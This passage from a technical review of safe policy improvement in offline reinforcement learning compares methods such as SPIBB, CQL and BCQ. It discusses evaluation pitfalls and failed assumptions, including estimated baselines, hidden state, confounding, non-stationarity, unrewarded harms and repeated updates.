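| Atari | 3 | Much better | Slightly better than BCQ, about equal to CQL |

These results are for a version of deep-SPIBB with separate budgets for training and for the final policy.

On Atari, pessimism never matched behaviour cloning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that, when the penalty is large, a pessimistic policy chooses the actions with the lowest estimated uncertainty, and those estimates may be wrong. Deep-SPIBB with a budget of zero imitates the logged actions however bad the uncertainty estimates are, so they argue that tuning the budget can always recover at least the baseline's performance. However, an estimated baseline can perform worse than the true one. On the helicopter task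 with 10,000 transitions, Simão and colleagues' two estimated baselines scored 1.88 and 1.26 when run by themselves, compared with 2.27 for the true baseline.

It is also unclear how much the ensemble contributes. On the Atari game Seaquest, using only 1/√β̂(a | s), without any state uncertainty, worked better than training an ensemble on states and actions together. The estimate of which actions are common may therefore explain much of the benefit, and BCQ already uses that information.

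These experiments measure only average performance. With ten logs, a method that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never failing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried four settings per method, ran every resulting policy for 50 episodes in the simulator and reported the best setting.

### CQL on small problems and in a warehouse

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* compares CQL and SPIBB by their 5%-CVaR, the average result over the worst 5% of runs. In its example, the first state has ten actions. The baseline usually takes a mediocre one, another is the best, and the other eight lead to very low values that are hard to recognise from the log. CQL stays with the mediocre action when its penalty is strong and can choose a bad action when the penalty is weak. Neither CQL nor SPIBB reliably learned a safe policy.

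PQI, a pessimistic method that penalises rarely visited states, fails on a second example. The best action leads to many different good states, each of them rare in the log. Together, these states provide enough data to show that the action is good, but PQI penalises each one separately and fails to choose it. Both examples were designed to expose these weaknesses, so they don't indicate how common such failures are in practice.

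*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares deep methods with the policy in use at a warehouse and reports every training run separately. It estimates performance by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a Q-function for a fixed policy on the log. The ranges cover five training runs:

| Method | Change in FQE value | Change in immediate reward |
|---|---|---|
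| CQL | +19% to +27% | −226% to +17% |
| BCQ | +10% to +11% | −2% to +4% |
| TD3+BC | +9% to +11% | −12% to +1% |

CQL has clearly the highest FQE estimate in every run, but its average immediate reward fell by more than 70% in four of the five. Both results could be accurate if the policy gives up immediate reward for more later. But FQE could also be overestimating the policy's value, because FQE's training targets include values of actions that may not be in the log. A user can't tell which explanation is correct without running the policies.

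### Why benchmark scores don't settle the question

Most papers on deep offline methods report average returns over a few training runs on standard datasets such as D4RL. These runs usually reuse the same log with different random seeds, so they measure how stable the training is but not how results would vary with a different log, which a safe-improvement guarantee also covers. With so few runs, failures are also easy to miss.

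Published scores also depend on information that a user with only logged data doesn't have. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers tune their methods by running policies in the environment, often without stating how many episodes this took. They distinguish this from zero-shot offline learning, in which a user trains one policy and deploys it without testing. Safe policy improvement is meant for the zero-shot case, so scores obtained by trying many policies overstate what its users can expect.

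Even the choice of when to stop training can change a ranking. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), TD3+BC's total score on D4RL's locomotion tasks was 737.8 at its best but 597.7 at the end of training. A modified CQL had the highest final total, 717.9, so comparing TD3+BC's best score with the other methods' final scores would make TD3+BC appear to lead.

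Jackson and colleagues propose counting the test episodes. They train 20 policies per method with settings drawn at random from the published ranges, then simulate a user who can try eight of them, one episode at a time. No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, ranked first at some number of test episodes on five datasets, and IQL on four. MOPO and MOReL did no better than behaviour cloning on any dataset outside locomotion.

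Brief testing can even lead to a worse choice of policy. Some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum return. A user who tests each policy for one episode may pick one of these lower-average policies after a lucky episode, and this became more likely as the user tried more policies.

### Choosing settings from the log alone

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirmed that offline methods are sensitive to their settings and proposed ranking their policies by FQE, which it found more accurate than the values the methods learn themselves. However, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) say in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the study's FQE estimates were substantially too high in several domains, and that FQE has settings of its own that needed online tuning.

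The hardest setting to choose is how closely the new policy should follow the old one. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this arguably the most important setting and explains that offline estimates can't be relied on to tune it, because they become less reliable as the policy moves further from the logged data, and the right setting depends on where they stop being trustworthy. The paper's method lets the user adjust the setting while the policy is running, which requires someone to watch the policy and react.

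Fellows and colleagues instead train an ensemble of models of the environment on the log. Their method, SOReL, runs a policy in every model, uses the median return as its estimate, and uses the spread of returns to measure how reliable that estimate is. On simulated robot tasks, its average error was less than a quarter of FQE's. A related method, TOReL, chooses settings for other algorithms, including IQL and ReBRAC. It matched or beat FQE-based selection and, without any test episodes, did about as well as Jackson and colleagues' online procedure.

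This is probably the most promising solution to the tuning problem so far, but it doesn't guarantee safe improvement. All the models learn from the same log, so they can share its errors. Choosing the setting with the highest estimate also favours settings that were overestimated by chance, as with the greedy planner. A test on held-out data would correct for that selection however the user chose the settings, if the episodes are short enough for importance sampling to work.

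### What a fair comparison would report

The tabular experiments already come close. Wienhöft and colleagues draw 1,000 new logs of each size and report the mean, 10%-CVaR and 1%-CVaR next to the scores of the baseline and the optimal policy. A comparison that includes deep methods would need the following:

1. Choose one environment and one baseline, and draw many new logs with that baseline. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails less than 5% of the time, it takes at least 59 logs, and more if any failure occurs.
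2. Give every method the same logs and the same knowledge of the baseline, either its exact probabilities or only the logged actions.
3. Choose the settings separately for each log, without running any policy in the environment.
4. Run each final policy long enough for the noise in its measured performance to be small compared with ζ.
5. Report how often each method falls more than ζ below the baseline, along with its mean, its CVaR and the baseline's own score.

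The mean is needed because a method that always returns the baseline never fails. Simão and colleagues' helicopter study meets most of these conditions, but they tuned the settings in the simulator and didn't include BCQ, CQL, IQL or TD3+BC. None of the experiments above measures how often those four fall below a baseline across many redrawn logs.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave this out. One helicopter run with 10,000 transitions took Laroche and colleagues about an hour. Jackson and colleagues' implementations train TD3+BC in 3.1 minutes, IQL in 4.0 and CQL in 9.8 on a standard locomotion dataset. At that speed, training all three once on each of 59 logs would take about 17 hours on one graphics processor, and trying eight settings per method would take less than six days.

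## When the assumptions fail, and how to check them

Nearly all the experiments ran in simulators, where the researchers knew the baseline policy, recorded the whole state and kept the process fixed. A real log may meet none of these conditions. The failure probability δ only limits the chance that an unlucky sample breaks the guarantee. If an assumption is false, more data just narrows the intervals around the wrong values.

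### A baseline nobody wrote down

SPIBB copies the baseline policy's action probabilities, and importance sampling divides by them. A hospital or call centre often has only a record of what people did, so it has to estimate these probabilities. If the estimates are wrong, SPIBB falls back on a policy that nobody has used and that may be worse than the one in place.

Simão and colleagues estimate each probability as the action's share of the visits to a state. The previous section gave their bound on the extra loss this causes. Their proof splits the comparison with the true baseline into two gaps:

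- SPIBB's own theorem limits the gap between the new policy and the estimated baseline, on the assumption that the estimated baseline could have produced the log.
- The gap between the estimated and the true baseline is at most R_max times the total difference in how often the two visit each state-action pair. A bound much like the L1 bound limits that difference.

No choice of N∧ can shrink the second gap. Otherwise, a user could take an empty log, claim that an optimal policy produced it, and obtain a guarantee relative to that policy. The gap shrinks with the number of episodes rather than the number of transitions, because steps within an episode depend on one another. A few very long episodes therefore support only a weak guarantee.

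The finite-state experiments used the random MDPs described earlier, with a strong baseline (η = 0.9) and 250,000 runs per setting. With few episodes, the estimated baseline scored slightly below the true one on average and far below it in bad runs. The score that 99% of SPIBB's runs exceeded was at first close to the estimated baseline's, but by about 100 episodes it matched the score for SPIBB using exact probabilities.

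On average, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with the estimate. Simão and colleagues suggest that chance errors in the estimate help more than they hurt, because the new policy benefits when a good action is overweighted, while the planner can avoid states where a bad one is. That seems plausible, but an average gain does not protect a user whose log happens to be unrepresentative.

A user can check the estimate on held-out episodes. Across the steps where it gives some action a probability of about 10%, that action should occur about 10% of the time.

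### Logs from a different policy

SPIBB's proof assumes that the baseline policy produced the log. Suppose a different policy produced it, and a free action leads to a state where the baseline usually takes some action x but the logging policy almost never did. The free action may have hundreds of samples, yet the estimate of what follows it under the baseline depends on one or two samples of x. SPIBB's bound doesn't account for the error this causes.

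Laroche and colleagues argue that, in practice, the assumption only ensures that the log contains the routes the baseline tends to take. SPIBB's good results on their logs of random moves are only weak evidence for this, because random moves on a 25-cell grid soon cover every route. A log from an older system that tended to take different routes could be much larger and still lack the ones the current system takes.

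This failure is easy to detect if the baseline's probabilities are available. In the three-setting service, B should appear about 30 times in 3,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A log that contains B 60 times almost certainly came from some other policy.

If several known policies produced the log, importance sampling still works, because each episode can be weighted using the action probabilities of the policy that generated it. The uncertainty sets of Petrik and colleagues also remain valid, because they describe the Markov decision process rather than the policies that collected the data.

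### Hidden state

A maintenance log may record a machine's temperature but not its wear. Each recorded state then covers a mixture of true states, and the mixture depends on the policy. If the baseline policy services every machine monthly, a machine with a normal temperature usually has little wear. Under a policy that services machines less often, a machine with the same temperature is more likely to have a worn part, so the logged transition frequencies no longer apply, even if they were estimated from many samples.

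The usual remedy is to include some history in the state. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, describe both policies as controllers with a small memory. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker only partly observes the state. The controller chooses an action from its memory and the current observation, then updates the memory. SPIBB treats each pair of memory and observation as a state. The guarantee assumes that every longer history is equivalent to one with at most k observations, meaning that the same rewards and probabilities follow both.

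With ten possible observations and a memory of two, there are up to 11² = 121 memory contents and 1,210 pairs of memory content and observation. Simão and colleagues replace 2^1210 in SPIBB's bound with 2^10, because only the next observation is uncertain after an action. With four actions and δ = 0.05, this reduces the logarithm from 851 to 19. But their proof appears to have the same gap as the proof by Wienhöft and colleagues, because a stretch of frozen actions could end in any of the 1,210 pairs.

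The method was tested on three problems, with 500 logs per setting. In a maze where the agent sees only the adjacent walls, a memory of two observations nearly satisfies the assumption. SPIBB improved on the baseline in this maze even with N∧ = 5, except for a drop in its 1%-CVaR.

In the other two problems, Tiger and Voicemail, the assumption fails for any finite memory. In Tiger, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and then opens one. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, -100 for opening the wrong one, and -1 for listening. If the sound comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time, opening the other door after one sound gives an average reward of -6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the average is 6.7. A policy that depends only on the last sound treats these two cases the same.

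In Voicemail, a machine asks a user whether to keep a message, receives an unreliable answer, and saves or deletes the message. The baseline policy had no memory, but acting partly at random made up for some of that. When the new policy had no memory either, SPIBB converged to a deterministic policy that was worse than the baseline. More data didn't help, because it only let SPIBB remove more of the baseline's randomness, and raising N∧ from 5 to 50 didn't fix the problem. SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline once the new policy could remember one more observation.

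This kind of failure can be detected in the log. Suppose an action in some state succeeded in 120 of 200 cases after one preceding state and in 80 of 200 after another. The difference is about four standard errors, so the recorded state leaves out something that matters. With hundreds of such comparisons, a few differences will look large by chance, so the test has to correct for multiple comparisons. The test also uses only the immediately preceding state, so it can miss a dependence on something earlier.

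### Unrecorded reasons for past decisions

More memory doesn't help if the people who produced the log acted on information that it leaves out. Suppose the service has easy and hard customers, and easy ones succeed 40 percentage points more often with any setting. Setting C lowers every customer's chance by 5 points compared with A. Staff can see who is easy, and they mostly give those customers C:

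| Setting | Share of easy customers | Success, easy | Success, hard | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 87.5% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The log shows the same success rates as before, so SPIBB moves A's probability to C and estimates a success rate of 0.801. But the new policy gives C to everyone, easy or hard, and its actual success rate is about 0.711, which is 0.03 below the baseline. A longer log would only narrow C's interval around 0.80. The policy would also pass a held-out test, because the held-out episodes have the same bias.

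Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe a condition called sequential ignorability, which requires that, given the recorded history, the logged action be independent of what would have happened under each possible sequence of actions. They point out that clinicians often violate it by relying on unrecorded information, such as conversations and how a patient looks. If the influence of such information can be arbitrarily strong, no method can determine a new policy's performance from the log.

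Namkoong and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of an action, and compute the worst performance consistent with that limit. In the service, the odds of C over A are seven times as high for easy customers as for hard ones. An analysis that allows a sevenfold shift therefore cannot rule out that C is worse than A.

The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a hidden factor can put each action probability off by 10%, the importance weight of a 20-step episode can be off by a factor of 6.7. Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the hidden factor affects only one decision. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An unrecorded condition, such as undiagnosed heart failure, may delay the first antibiotics, but staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations, their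 bounds could still certify some policies, whereas a cruder worst-case bound certified almost nothing even when confounding was negligible. Their theorem applies to large samples, so it doesn't give a δ for a particular log.

The only direct check is to collect some of the data differently. If a computer assigned C at random in 200 episodes, about 71% would succeed instead of 80%, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

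### A process that changes

A log describes the past, and the new policy will run in the future. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, first show why a limit on the speed of change is not enough. If the transition probabilities of each pair move by at most ε_P in L1 distance between episodes, and the rewards stay fixed, a policy's performance can change per episode by up to

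γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × ε_P

With γ = 0.95 and ε_P = 0.001, this is 0.38 R_max. After 100 episodes it is 38 R_max, which is close to the most that any two returns can differ, 40 R_max.

Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's *performance* follows a smooth curve over time. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate policy with one part of the log and keep the rest for testing.
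2. Reweight each test episode to estimate what the candidate would have earned at that time, and do the same for the old policy.
3. Fit a curve to each series and extend it to the future episode of interest.
4. Flip the signs of the fitting errors at random, refit the curve and repeat many times, to get a confidence interval for each forecast.
5. Switch only if the candidate's lower limit is above the old policy's upper limit.

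The intervals are exact only in the limit of many episodes. SPIN also requires that the change doesn't depend on the actions taken, and that performance never jumps, as it might after a sensor upgrade. A standard goodness-of-fit test can show whether the curve fits the data.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the seasons. They allowed a 5% failure rate and compared SPIN with a similar method that assumes a fixed process:

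| Speed of change | Failures, SPIN | Failures, fixed process assumed | Gain, SPIN | Gain, fixed process assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The method that ignores change performed worst when the change was slowest. Faster change makes the estimates noisier, so statistical confidence is more often too low for the method to switch policies, and it keeps the old one. Dismissing a slow drift as harmless may therefore be a mistake. SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded 5% at the higher speeds but was still far lower than that of the method that ignores change.

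A simple first check is to split the log by date and compare the transition frequencies. After deployment, it helps to keep the old policy running in a small share of episodes, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether poor results come from the new policy or from a change in conditions.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

Suppose C injures 1% of customers and the other two settings injure 0.1%, but the reward counts only successes. Moving A's probability to C raises the success rate from 0.741 to 0.801 and more than doubles the injury rate, from 0.45% to 0.99%. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the reward, which doesn't include injuries.

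Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the guarantee to several signals at once, such as success and injury, with costs counted as negative rewards:

P( ρ_k(π) ≥ ρ_k(π_b) − ζ for every signal k ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user gives each signal a weight, and the method maximises the weighted sum within Soft-SPIBB's budget. In every state, the new policy's actions must also be at least as good on average as the baseline's for each signal separately, according to the estimated model. Adding signals requires little extra data, because the error bounds depend only logarithmically on the number of signals. A second version tests each of d signals on held-out data, with a failure probability of δ/d per test.

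Satija and colleagues state that the loss on each signal is at most εV_max/(1 − γ). This bound relies on a condition much like the one in the theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, which Scholl and colleagues later repaired, so its proof may need the same repair. Their method can also enforce a fixed limit on a cost, and it returns "no solution found" if the data can't support the limit.

On 100 random grids with pits to avoid, maximising only the weighted sum of the signals often made one of them worse than under the baseline, regardless of the amount of logged data. Both versions of the new method kept the rate of such failures below the permitted 10%.

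They also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The main reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, and a second signal penalised treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. In 722 of the 750 patient states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy trained only for survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states. The new method, with equal weights on both signals, produced a policy that recommended them in 93.

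The estimated survival scores are suspiciously high. The survival-only policy scored 97.7, which corresponds to about 99% of patients surviving, compared with about 82% under the clinicians. Bias from unrecorded causes or rare treatments seems a more likely explanation than a policy that prevents nearly all sepsis deaths. Satija and colleagues warn against reading their results as a sign that the policies are ready for use.

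For larger problems, Chemingui and colleagues fold the cost into the reward. To keep the expected cost below κ, they train any offline algorithm on the reward

r − λ ( c − (1 − γ)κ )

where c is the cost of a step, and they adjust λ during training. Choosing between just two values of λ already worked well in their tests, and using more than five added little. The result has no finite-data guarantee that a user could compute.

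### Blocking dangerous actions

A limit on average cost still allows a rare disaster if the other episodes have low costs. The shield that Galesloot and colleagues add to SPIBB instead removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows leaves open a way to reach a target safely with probability at least 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk. However, the risks of several allowed actions can add up to more than θ. With θ = 0.2, for example, three actions in a row that each carry a 10% risk give a total risk of about 27%.

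The shield can also be very cautious when data is scarce. On a 25-cell grid with four moves, four possible next cells per move, δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, it blocks any move that could lead straight into an unsafe cell until the log has at least 112 samples of that move, even if none of them ended there. The theory assumes that every state keeps at least one allowed action. If no action in a state qualifies, the practical version allows the least risky one and any others with similar risk, so the threshold no longer holds in that state.

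The shield also changes the improvement guarantee. It removes the dangerous actions from the baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the allowed ones. SPIBB then aims to improve on this shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the original. SPIBB's proof doesn't strictly apply, because the shielded baseline didn't produce the log.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. On the largest problem, a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the shielded methods' 1%-CVaR was above the unshielded methods' *average* at every log size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, shielded policies trained on small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Larger logs sometimes made the shielded baseline worse, because they narrowed the intervals, which let more risky actions pass the same threshold.

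In all four benchmarks, entering an unsafe state also lowers the reward, and the paper uses returns as part of its evidence for safety. The experiments therefore don't test the case that most motivates a shield, where the reward doesn't penalize the harm.

### Repeated updates

A service that updates its policy every month uses the guarantee again and again. If each of 20 independent updates fails with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one fails is

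1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

To keep the total failure probability at most 5%, the service can give each of the 20 updates a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The union bound guarantees this total even if the updates aren't independent. If the number of updates isn't known in advance, update number k can get 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The first then gets 0.025 and the twentieth about 0.0001, and the total never exceeds 0.05.

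Lowering the allowed failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0025 requires moderately more samples. A Hoeffding interval of the same width around one success rate needs 81% more, while SPIBB's threshold on the 25-cell grid needs only 12% more.

The allowed loss ζ also accumulates across updates. With ζ = 0.02, twenty updates could lower the success rate by 0.40 even if every guarantee holds. Setting ζ = 0 prevents this, as does comparing every new policy with the original baseline instead of the latest policy.

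Each update also changes what the next log contains. Once SPIBB has moved all of A's probability to C, the service stops collecting data on A, so SPIBB can't bring A back even if A later becomes the better setting. Laroche and colleagues suspect that their Π≤b variant may suit repeated updates less well for a similar reason: it drops poorly sampled actions that may be worth exploring. Keeping a small probability on each acceptable action avoids this problem. Pooling the old and new logs doesn't solve it, and also breaks the assumption that one baseline produced all the data.

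Chandak and colleagues, like Thomas and colleagues, reuse old test episodes in later updates. They found the resulting error negligible compared with the error from ignoring changes in the environment.

Methods that learn while running must meet a stricter requirement, because every episode has to be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the expected cost below a limit in every episode with high probability, but it needs a prior model with a known error bound and a starting policy known to be safe.

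### Questions to ask

Anyone who claims a guarantee of safe improvement should be able to answer these questions:

- How large is ζ compared with the range of possible returns, and does δ refer to repeated logs or to a posterior distribution?
- Does the theorem cover the algorithm that actually ran, at the threshold it used?
- Which policy produced the log, and are its action probabilities exact or estimated?
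- Could whoever chose the logged actions see anything that the log leaves out?
- Do the transition frequencies depend on earlier states or on the date?
- Which harms does the reward ignore, and what limits them?
- How many candidates, tests and updates share the same δ?
- Who will notice if the new policy is worse, and how quickly can they restore the old one?
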